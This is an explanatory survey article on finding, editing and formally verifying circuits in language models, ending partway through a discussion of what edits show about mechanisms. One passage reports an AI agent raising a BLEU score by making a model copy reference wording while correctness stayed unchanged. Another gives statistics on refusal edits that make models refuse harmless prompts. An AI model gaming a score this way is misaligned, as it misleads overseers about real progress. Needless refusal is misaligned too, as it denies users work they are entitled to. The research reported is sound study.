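# Editing and Verifying Circuits in Language Models

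## Circuits, edits and formal proofs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained neural network's internal numbers to work out how it computes its outputs. In language models, they often look for circuits, which are small parts of a model that together produce one particular behaviour. Once they find a circuit, they can try to edit it without changing the rest of the model, perhaps to remove a dangerous skill. They usually check the result by running the edited model on test prompts. Formal verification, a branch of computer science developed for ordinary software, provides a stricter check by proving mathematically that a program does what it should on every input in a stated set.

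*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. One simple task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The paper traces this behaviour to two neurons in the earliest MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10. One neuron is active on any opening mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. The head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. Across the paper's tasks, freezing everything outside such a circuit at its average value left performance intact, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged it.

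Suppose someone alters that head so that the model always closes strings with a double quotation mark. The change might work only on the strings that were tested, and it might affect other behavior. Side effects are a concern even in this unusually tidy model. The circuit's parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses 9 of them, so an edit to those parts may disturb whatever the other 32 carry.

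### The model as a graph

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called its embedding and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately through a row of neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these pieces fit together. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream. A head or an MLP block reads the stream, computes something, and adds its output back in. At any depth, then, the stream at a position is a plain sum,

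$$r = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and the $c_i$ are the outputs of all the heads and blocks so far. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, its logit.

Because the components' outputs are summed, a component in layer 10 can read the output of one in layer 0 directly. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component's output can reach another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 arrows in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Its nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or smaller units such as the single neurons that Gao and colleagues used.

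An editor can easily remove a head by removing its term from the sum, but this is risky because it changes the input to every later component that reads the stream.

### Finding the circuit

Ablation is the bluntest way to learn what a component does. It involves switching the component off and seeing what breaks. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods remove everything the component carried, whether or not it was relevant to the behaviour.

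Patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for each component. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so a component that moves the answer must carry information about which landmark it is.

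The direction of the swap affects what a patching experiment reveals. A clean prompt elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one does not. Researchers can copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) to see what breaks the behaviour, or copy them the other way (denoising) to see what restores it. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If A or B alone is enough, noising only one has no effect, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes more generally that a successful patch identifies a set of components that can shift the behaviour, but does not show that the model needs them or has no other way to produce it.

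Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is expensive, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in a loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $s$ is the clean prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield a score for every edge.

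This is a straight-line extrapolation from a single point, and it fails where the loss is flat. Let the loss be $\max(0, 1-z)$, with $z = 2$ on the clean input and $z' = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at $z = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over $m$ points on the line between the two inputs. They chose $m = 5$, which here gives the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two points and zero at the others, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying by $z' - z = -2$ gives a score of 0.8, compared with the true change of 1. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores reproduced the full model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's circuits did. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the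 method still needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, and not every behaviour has one.

Circuits can be hard to target with edits because their components are often shared between tasks or vary between examples of the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG on six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. When they ablated a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks, accuracy on the task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated the circuits of other tasks. Most of these circuits shared the same few MLP blocks. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific, but they differed greatly from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit.

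### Ablation, weight changes and steering

Ablation is also an edit if the component stays switched off. Ablating the string-closing head would remove the model's information about which mark opened the string and disable anything else the head does.

A weight change alters some of the model's stored numbers. It can be very narrow. For example, if an engineer set to zero the one weight through which the head reads the neuron for the type of mark, the head could still find the opening mark but could not identify its type. A weight change can also be broad, as when an engineer retrains a whole block.

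Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as those that call for a double quotation mark and those that call for a single one. A multiplier, called the dose, sets its strength. Steering adds the vector even when the text has nothing to do with quotation marks, so side effects are hard to avoid. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) treats steering as a change to a layer's bias (the constant that the layer adds to its neurons' inputs), so one method of proof covers all three kinds of edit.

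### From tests to a proof

The difference between testing and proof shows up in a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU, a common choice of neuron, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone claims that the network's output $y$ never exceeds 0.4 and tests it at $x = 0$, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which are all consistent with the claim, but the claim is false because the output at $x = 0.5$ is 0.5. One more test at the midpoint would have caught the error, but when a network has thousands of inputs, nobody knows which points to test.

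To prove something about all inputs, one first writes the network as a logical formula. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, both give the general recipe, in which each ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases. For this network the formula requires all of the following to hold:

- $0 \le x \le 1$
- either $x > 0$ and $h_1 = x$, or $x \le 0$ and $h_1 = 0$
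- either $2x - 1 > 0$ and $h_2 = 2x - 1$, or $2x - 1 \le 0$ and $h_2 = 0$
- $y = h_1 - h_2$

To check the weaker claim that $y \le 0.6$ everywhere, we negate it by adding the line $y > 0.6$, then ask whether any values of $x$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ satisfy the whole list. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that answers such questions. There are four cases. If both neurons are on, then $x > 0.5$ and $y = x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x$, which is below 0.5. If only the first is on, then $y = x$ and $x \le 0.5$. If both are off, then $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. The second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. No case allows $y > 0.6$, so the solver reports that the list is unsatisfiable.

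"No counterexample exists" means that the solver has ruled out every case into which the inputs can fall. Its four short arguments cover infinitely many values of $x$, which sampling could not do. If the added line is $y > 0.4$ instead, the list has solutions, and the solver returns one, such as $x = 0.5$. A record of the unsatisfiable query that someone else can re-run is a certificate, and in this case it contains a proof.

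An edit changes a few numbers in the formula, and the solver can then run again. Ablating the first neuron gives $y = -h_2$, which is never positive, so the edit provably removes whatever a positive output signalled for every $x$. Setting the second neuron's output weight to zero gives $y = x$, so the claim $y \le 0.6$ now fails, with $x = 1$ as a counterexample. Steering by adding 0.5 to the second neuron's input lowers the peak from 0.5 to 0.25, but makes $y$ negative for every $x$ above 0.5. Checking only the peak would miss this problem, but using the solver to check whether $y$ still stays at or above zero would reveal it.

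All these claims are about a continuous region, the interval from 0 to 1. With a language model, it matters which set of inputs a claim covers, because a proof for one set doesn't establish the claim for the others. The set may be a finite list of prompts, such as the 1,280 that come with the quote-closing circuit that Somani (2026) rebuilt and verified in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Running the model on every prompt in such a list settles many questions without a solver. The set may instead be a region of vectors around some prompts' embeddings, though nearly all of those vectors correspond to no actual text. Or it may be everything anyone could type, which is usually what people care about when they ask whether an edit worked.

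The formula also differs slightly from the running program, because the solver uses exact arithmetic and the program rounds its numbers. Uddin and colleagues put the discrepancy at about $10^{-13}$ for their models, and re-proved their main exact claims with a margin well above that.

### Exact solvers and fast bounds

A verification method is sound if it never confirms a false claim, and complete if it confirms every true one. Given enough time, an SMT solver is both sound and complete for networks made only of linear steps and ReLUs.

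The difficulty is the time these proofs can take. Two neurons gave four combinations of cases, but thirty give more than a billion. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but the underlying problem is NP-complete, as Albarghouthi notes, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Uddin and colleagues timed the solver Z3 on a simplified transformer. With one head, vectors of 8 numbers and texts of 6 tokens, Z3 proved a claim about all possible texts in 40 seconds, or 230 seconds when they also allowed small disturbances to the embeddings. With vectors of 12 numbers, the query that allowed disturbances exceeded their 300-second limit. By comparison, GPT-2 small has 144 heads and vectors of 768 numbers.

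Standard transformers raise a further obstacle because they use operations outside the linear arithmetic in which the solver is sure to reach an answer. Attention normally uses softmax, which is built from exponentials, and LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step, uses division and square roots. Getting an exact answer from such a solver requires replacing these parts with simpler ones.

Bound propagation gives up completeness to gain speed. Its simplest form computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. In the example, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ do too, and $y$ therefore lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to show that $y \le 0.6$. Its upper bound combines $h_1 = 1$, which happens only at $x = 1$, with $h_2 = 0$, which happens only when $x \le 0.5$. The method allows this impossible combination because it lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary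 independently, although both depend on the same $x$.

One remedy is to cut the region into pieces. Ranges do confirm $y \le 0.6$ if one treats 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1 separately. Another is to carry straight lines instead of ranges, as a widely used method called CROWN does. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never less than $z/2$, the second neuron satisfies $h_2 \ge x - 0.5$, and so

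$$y = x - h_2 \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5,$$

which is the true maximum, with no case split at all. The slope of one half was a lucky choice: a slope of 0 or 1 would have given a bound of 1. In a deep network there is one such choice for every neuron that might be on or off, and the slack builds up from layer to layer.

Linear bounds can also enclose softmax and LayerNorm, so bound propagation can handle networks that the exact solver cannot. Uddin and colleagues used it on a standard two-layer transformer with disturbances in 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as Z3 could handle. According to Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, most practical work on larger networks also gives up exactness for scale. A yearly competition compares verification tools on scalability and speed, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th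 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

When bound propagation fails to confirm a claim, the output doesn't show whether the claim is false or the bounds are too loose. Uddin and colleagues therefore also searched for the smallest disturbance that breaks each claim. The true limit lies between the largest disturbance they could prove harmless and the smallest one they found to be harmful. On their standard transformer, the smallest disturbance found to be harmful was between three and ten times the size of the largest one proven harmless.

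## How circuits are edited and what the edits achieve

Researchers have edited language models far too large for an exact solver, and they judge those edits by testing. The first widely used methods changed single facts. ROME (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022) traces a fact to the MLP blocks in a model's middle layers and overwrites it there, and MEMIT (2023) extends the approach to thousands of facts. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues note in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) that researchers in this line of work count an edit as a success if it changes the target behaviour and leaves the rest intact.

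ROME's edit has a simple form that many later edits share. It adds the product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, to a weight matrix $W$. When the matrix then receives an input $h$, its output becomes

$$(W + uv^\top)h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u.$$

A rank-one edit adds the vector $u$, scaled by $v \cdot h$, to the output for each input $h$. Ideally, $v \cdot h$ would be large on the inputs the editor wants to affect and zero on all others.

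### Restricting a refusal edit to a circuit

To edit a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, some newer methods first look for the circuit behind it, because there is no single statement to overwrite. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to make a model refuse more harmful requests of one kind, such as requests for help with a crime, while still answering harmless ones.

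The researchers first choose which weights may change. For each harmful prompt, they run the model twice, once with the opening of a refusal added after the prompt ("clean") and once with the opening of a compliant answer ("corrupted"). For each MLP neuron, EAP-IG, the gradient method described above, then estimates how much the next-token probabilities would change if that neuron took its value from the corrupted run. A neuron's score is the average of its absolute estimates over many prompts, and the researchers keep the top 15 or 20% of neurons across all layers. Each neuron has one column in its block's output matrix, the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. The chosen neurons' columns form the mask and hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

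The researchers next fine-tune two copies of the model, meaning that they continue its training on a small set of examples. One copy, $\theta^+$, trains on harmful prompts followed by refusals. The other, $\theta^-$, trains on the same prompts followed by compliant openings. At every step they set the gradient to zero outside the mask, so nothing else in either copy can move. Finally they add the difference between the copies to the original weights $\theta_0$:

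$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the general layout of the prompts, and leave what separates refusing from complying. The researchers try values of the strength $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 3 and choose the one that gives the most refusals of harmful prompts, with refusals of harmless prompts capped at 10% (15% for health and legal advice). Neither fine-tune includes any harmless prompts, so this cap is the only direct protection against needless refusals during editing.

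The crime edit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, gave these results:

| Method | Harmful crime prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Steering on every prompt | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Weight edit without the mask | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Weight edit with the mask | 83.6% | 2.6% |

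Both weight edits change the same family of matrices, but one can change every column, while the other uses a mask to change only chosen columns. The masked edit reduced needless refusals by 12.8 points, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 2.4 points. Steering gated by a classifier did about as well here but was erratic elsewhere. With this method, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts. Steering also requires extra components every time the model runs, whereas the edited weights work like any other model file.

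Crime is also the category in which the mask helped Llama-3.1-8B most. Averaged over the five categories that Kasliwal and colleagues tested (crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content), the edited model refused 65.0% of harmful prompts with or without the mask. The mask lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 8.3% to 5.6% on average, but raised them from 3.8% to 7.2% for sexual content. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, the mask increased refusals of harmful prompts from 65.9% to 69.0% and left refusals of harmless prompts at slightly over 5%. These gains are modest, and each figure comes from a single training run.

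### The inverse mask

If EAP-IG finds the neurons that matter for refusal, editing the neurons it ranks lowest should have much less effect. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this by building an inverse mask of the same size from the lowest-ranked neurons. They kept the training data, the optimiser and the strength $\alpha$ the same.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen mask produced an average refusal rate on harmful prompts about 20 points higher than the inverse mask, which selects the neurons that EAP-IG ranked lowest. The gap was widest for health advice, at 51.4% against 19.0%. On Gemma-3-4B, the average gap was only about 3.6 points, 69.0% against 65.4%. The unedited Gemma model refused 22.6% of these prompts, so the inverse mask achieved more than nine tenths of the chosen mask's improvement on Gemma, compared with nearly half on Llama.

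On Gemma, the inverse mask caused more refusals of harmless prompts than the chosen mask, 8.2% on average against 5.6%, mostly because the model with the health edit refused 26.4% of them. So the ranking carried some information about side effects even where it hardly affected the main result. The test also somewhat favours the chosen mask, since the researchers tuned $\alpha$ for it and reused that value for the inverse one.

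Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG selects causally relevant components rather than an arbitrary subset. The Llama results support this conclusion, but the Gemma results fit better with the view that many sets of neurons can learn to trigger refusal. If so, a successful edit in Gemma is weak evidence of where the original mechanism was.

### What else the refusal edit changed

The edits mostly preserved the model's general ability. The crime edit moved Llama-3.1-8B from 63.1% to 64.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 84.4% to 83.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer, its score fell from 73.9% to 73.0%. Other edits lowered the IFEval score more, by 8.5 points for sexual content and by 5 for health and legal advice.

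The crime edit was much less confined to its own category. SORRY-Bench tests models on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, many of them unrelated to the prompts used for the edit. After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 95% of the hate requests, up from 76.2%, and every legal-advice request, up from 65%. Refusals of health requests rose from 50% to 90%, above the 80% achieved by the health edit, though the benchmark has only about ten prompts per category.

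Kasliwal and colleagues count this as welcome transfer, and a developer who wants a stricter model might agree. Judged on precision, though, it is a large off-target effect, because an edit aimed at crime strengthened refusal in general. This is unsurprising because the openings that define "refusing" and "complying" are the same for every category, so the ranking and training focus more on refusal than on crime. The masks also overlap heavily. Across pairs of categories on Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 57% of the neurons in at least one of the two masks were in both. For two random masks, each containing a fifth of the neurons, the figure would be about 11%.

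### Amplifying a circuit for arithmetic

Refusal is a short, stereotyped response, whereas solving an arithmetic problem takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. An editor must therefore first decide where in the text to look for a circuit. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, that the same model wrote to the same problem.

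In one example, a class has 67 pupils, of whom 38 are girls and 29 are boys. The two solutions diverge after saying that six girls were absent, "but". If the next word is "the", the model reaches the right answer. If it is "no", the model reaches a wrong one. To find this point, the researchers give the model increasingly long beginnings of the incorrect solution and have it complete each one by always choosing the most likely next token. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from correct to incorrect. Choosing the first token at which the two solutions differ would often select a comma or full stop that doesn't affect the answer.

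They then search for components that favour the right token at that point. Every attention head and MLP neuron receives a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with that component's output multiplied by $1 + m_i$. (For the heads, the method treats the query, key and value parts separately.) An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$-(\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

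where $\ell_{\text{right}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the logits of the two competing tokens. The second term charges for every component used, so most of the numbers end at zero. The survivors are components whose output helps when doubled. The last step is ordinary training for at most 50 updates, applied only to these components.

On GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, the method improved accuracy by up to 11.4%, and the smallest edits modified 1.59% of the components. Scores on MMLU and two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness barely changed. The test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so the gain may not extend to new kinds of problem.

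Prakash and colleagues choose components by testing whether strengthening them improves the behaviour, rather than by patching. This test is closer to what the edit will do, but it does not guarantee that the model normally relies on these components to do arithmetic.

### Interference between circuits

The spread of the refusal edit suggests that editing one behaviour also changes others whose circuits overlap with it. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for patterns of logical inference, such as concluding from "A implies B" and "B implies C" that A implies C, or from "A implies B" and "not B" that A is false. The same pattern can appear in questions on different subjects, such as medicine and mathematics.

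An edit to a pattern should carry over to every subject (generality) and leave other patterns unchanged (locality). When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on single examples, larger training steps improved generality but worsened locality.

They then compared pairs of patterns. For each pattern they ran edge attribution patching on several examples, averaged the scores and kept the highest-scoring edges as its circuit. They measured the distance between two circuits in three ways, one of which was the share of edges that the circuits do not have in common. Next they fine-tuned the model on pattern $i$ and recorded how much its accuracy on pattern $j$ changed:

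$$\Delta_{i \to j} = \left|\,\mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{after editing } i) - \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{before})\,\right|.$$

Interference was greater when two circuits were closer, under all three measures of distance and across different random seeds and data samples. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to overlap. Their evidence is a negative correlation between distance and interference, which can help an editor choose which skills to test but does not guarantee that a distant skill is safe. The interference measure also ignores the sign of the change, so it counts accidental improvements as well as damage.

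Such a correlation would explain why clean edits are rare in ordinary models. Given the overlap that Li and Subramani found, an editor who works with whole MLP blocks will usually find the target's circuit close to many others. Lei and colleagues' method, REdit, trains the model before editing so that different examples of one pattern use similar circuits and different patterns use dissimilar ones. On Qwen-2.5-3B, edits made after this training had better generality and locality than those of competing methods. But the training also changes the weights broadly, and REdit needs two further safeguards to stop it from harming existing skills.

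Two edits can also interfere with each other. Kasliwal and colleagues merged their edits for sexual content and health advice into one Gemma-3-4B model. Refusals of harmful sexual requests fell from 88.2% to 82.2%, and refusals of harmful health requests fell from 53.0% to 39.6%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that merging made the edits more selective, but a weaker edit would also lower all three rates.

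### Language models as editors

In all these methods, people design a procedure and a program carries it out. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model do both. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra could run Python code on the weights and could run the small model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of texts.

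Qwen3.5-0.8B has a well-known tendency to repeat the same few lines until it reaches its token limit when it reasons at length before answering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed Astra's repair from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive passage of reasoning and a looping version. It averaged the residual stream over the looping texts and over the productive ones, subtracted the productive average from the looping average, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the direction $u$ in which the stream shifts when the model loops.

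The next step was to change what two MLP blocks, in layers 15 and 19, write along that direction. For a column $w_j$ of a block's output matrix, the edit is

$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer writes anything along $u$. Applying this edit to every column of both blocks raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Larger values of $\alpha$ worked better. A control that used a random direction reached only 12.5%. The final version used $\alpha = 6$ on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping. A column that previously wrote $a$ along $u$ now writes $a - 6a = -5a$, so it pushes the model away from the loop whenever it is active.

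Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covers $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. The IFEval score nearly tripled, because looping had spoiled those answers too.

The edit stopped the model from looping but probably taught it little mathematics. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that the unedited model already scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning switched off. Takehi and colleagues themselves could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite another researcher's test in which the Qwen gain shrank sharply under different settings for choosing the next token.

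Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is a form of steering. In each layer, the edit to the columns is a rank-one change, so it adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ to the residual stream, where $h$ holds the block's neuron activations. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. They write that Astra acted like a clever researcher who applied an existing technique to well-chosen synthetic data.

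Barry showed that a standard optimisation method can do much of the rest. Finding $u$ took Astra about 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error. Barry recorded the activations at looping tokens and at productive tokens, and asked a solver for the smallest $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}.$$

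The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from the loop, and the second limits the disturbance everywhere else to $\varepsilon$. No $v$ could meet every condition, so the solver traded violations against one another. With Astra's direction, the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test, and the edit changed an eighth as many weights. Unlike most of the other edits, this one also specifies in advance what should change and what should stay the same, though only for the recorded tokens.

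### Other repairs of the same fault

Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary gradient training of a similarly small number of weights. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, training the 140 weights with the largest gradients raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%. Astra's edit reached only about 19% under that limit, because the edited model still reasons at length. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit reached 52.1%, compared with 45.7% for Syed's best edit at full strength. Adding one of Syed's edits at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%.

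Syed's edits mostly changed weights in layers 0 to 2, where the activations they multiply are almost constant. A weight that multiplies a constant acts like a bias, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model reproduced the accuracy of one such edit. The positions of the edited weights mattered when the edit was small. Training 1,398 weights at random positions left accuracy at 16.3%, but training 139,750 at random positions worked about as well as training the chosen ones.

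A third repair comes from *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which Astra searched three times for an edit to the same model. All three searches led to changes in the MLP output matrix in layer 23. The best edit altered 1,023 weights in one column and raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.5 points. Another altered about a million weights and raised it by only 5 points. Edits to the first three layers, the middle of the network and layer 23 have now each stopped the same loops, so a successful repair at one site hardly shows that the fault was there.

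Larger and better models had less to repair. In six of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran over seven benchmarks, Astra kept the original weights. One candidate edit for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 raised practice scores in mathematics by 29.7 points but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500, where the unedited model already scored 97.7%. Such a gap between practice and test scores is expected when a search picks the best of many candidates on a small sample. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than from understanding the network.

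An edit can also raise a score without improving the skill it is meant to measure. Koltcov and colleagues asked an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to edit a small mathematics model that solves differential equations. The goal was to raise the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its answers match the wording of reference answers. By changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, the agent raised the score by 24 to 32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another. The researchers then substituted the answers back into the equations to check them, without showing the agent the results. The share of correct solutions had not changed, because the edited model had only started to write its formulas in the style of the references.

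### Writing a task into the weights

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked frontier models to add a skill to a model rather than repair a fault. They used six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital and adding 7 to a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B fails almost completely at these tasks when the prompt contains only a word or number, but gets 89.3% right when the prompt also contains 16 worked examples. The frontier models had to edit it so that it would succeed without the examples.

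Most of the editors measured how the 16 examples shift the residual stream at the last token and wrote that shift into the weights. In the sparsest edits, they repurposed an MLP neuron that was almost always inactive, setting its input weights to detect the prompt's format and its output column to add the shift. In the runs that finished, edits by two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, scored 88.5% and 90.4%, respectively. Fine-tuning on the same examples scored 86.5% to 88.2%. Counting the runs that Opus 5.5 left unfinished lowers its score to 80.5%.

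Much of this success depended on the exact format of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas reworded it as a question and answer, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. Telling an editor in advance that it would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights. The first edits were small because they used a narrow detector, which also limited them to one phrasing of the task.

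A small edit also did not guarantee small side effects. Edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered the edited model's accuracy on the other five tasks by an average of 13 points when the prompt included examples. That average includes two edits of only 4,478 weights. Edits by the Claude models did not change general measures of language ability.

### Blocked skills and missing skills

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested AI agents on 42 weight-editing tasks and concluded that they cannot yet patch language models. The tasks include reading a network's purpose from its weights, writing small networks from scratch and repairing faulty ones. The score for each task is

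$$S = S^+ \cdot e^{-2.23\,D} \cdot (1 - 0.1\,u_{\text{edit}}) \cdot (1 - 0.1\,c),$$

where $S^+$ is the improvement on the target and $D$ is the loss on unrelated benchmarks. The terms $u_{\text{edit}}$ and $c$ are the size of the edit and the computation used, each as a share of what the task allows. A loss of 10% on unrelated benchmarks cuts the score by a fifth. Few of the studies above build side effects into their measure of success in this way.

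On the 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57 on the nine it attempted. Both scored above 0.8 on writing small networks. When the task was to repair a language model, no agent produced a fix nearly as good as one found with gradients.

Astra and the Claude editors succeeded under much less restrictive conditions than those in WeightBench. WeightBench agents don't have the software for running the model and can take only a few metered measurements. Takehi and colleagues, and Skianis and Likas, let their editors run the model up to 50 times. Opus 5.5 took part in both WeightBench and the study by Skianis and Likas. The tasks differ, but its results suggest that a frontier model can edit a language model well when it can see what each attempt does, and much less well from the weights alone. WeightBench also did not test Astra, and its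 scores are lower bounds because runs flagged by its automatic audit count as zero until someone reviews them.

The benchmark also tests whether agents can distinguish a blocked skill from one the model never had, and decline to edit in the second case. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. The distinction between blocked and missing skills explains much of the pattern in the successful edits. Small changes were enough to bring out abilities that the models already had. Llama already refused some harmful prompts. The models that Prakash and colleagues edited could already produce a correct solution to each problem used. Qwen3.5-0.8B could do the mathematics when it did not loop, and Qwen2.5-0.5B could do the word tasks when it saw examples.

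Adding new computation harmed the prediction of ordinary text far more, in the one study that measured it. In a separate experiment, Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon a description of each task and a list of inputs without answers. For doubling a number and for adding 7, it wrote circuits that work digit by digit, and the edited models answered correctly for every unseen number in the test. Each circuit used about ten million weights. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 34 in one of the edited models and to 752,686 in the other. A model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 152,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 152,000.

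## What an edit's success or failure shows about the mechanism

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. The argument runs like this:

1. A search method picked out a component as the likely source of the behaviour.
2. Editing that component changed the behaviour in the expected way.
3. So the behaviour is located in that component.

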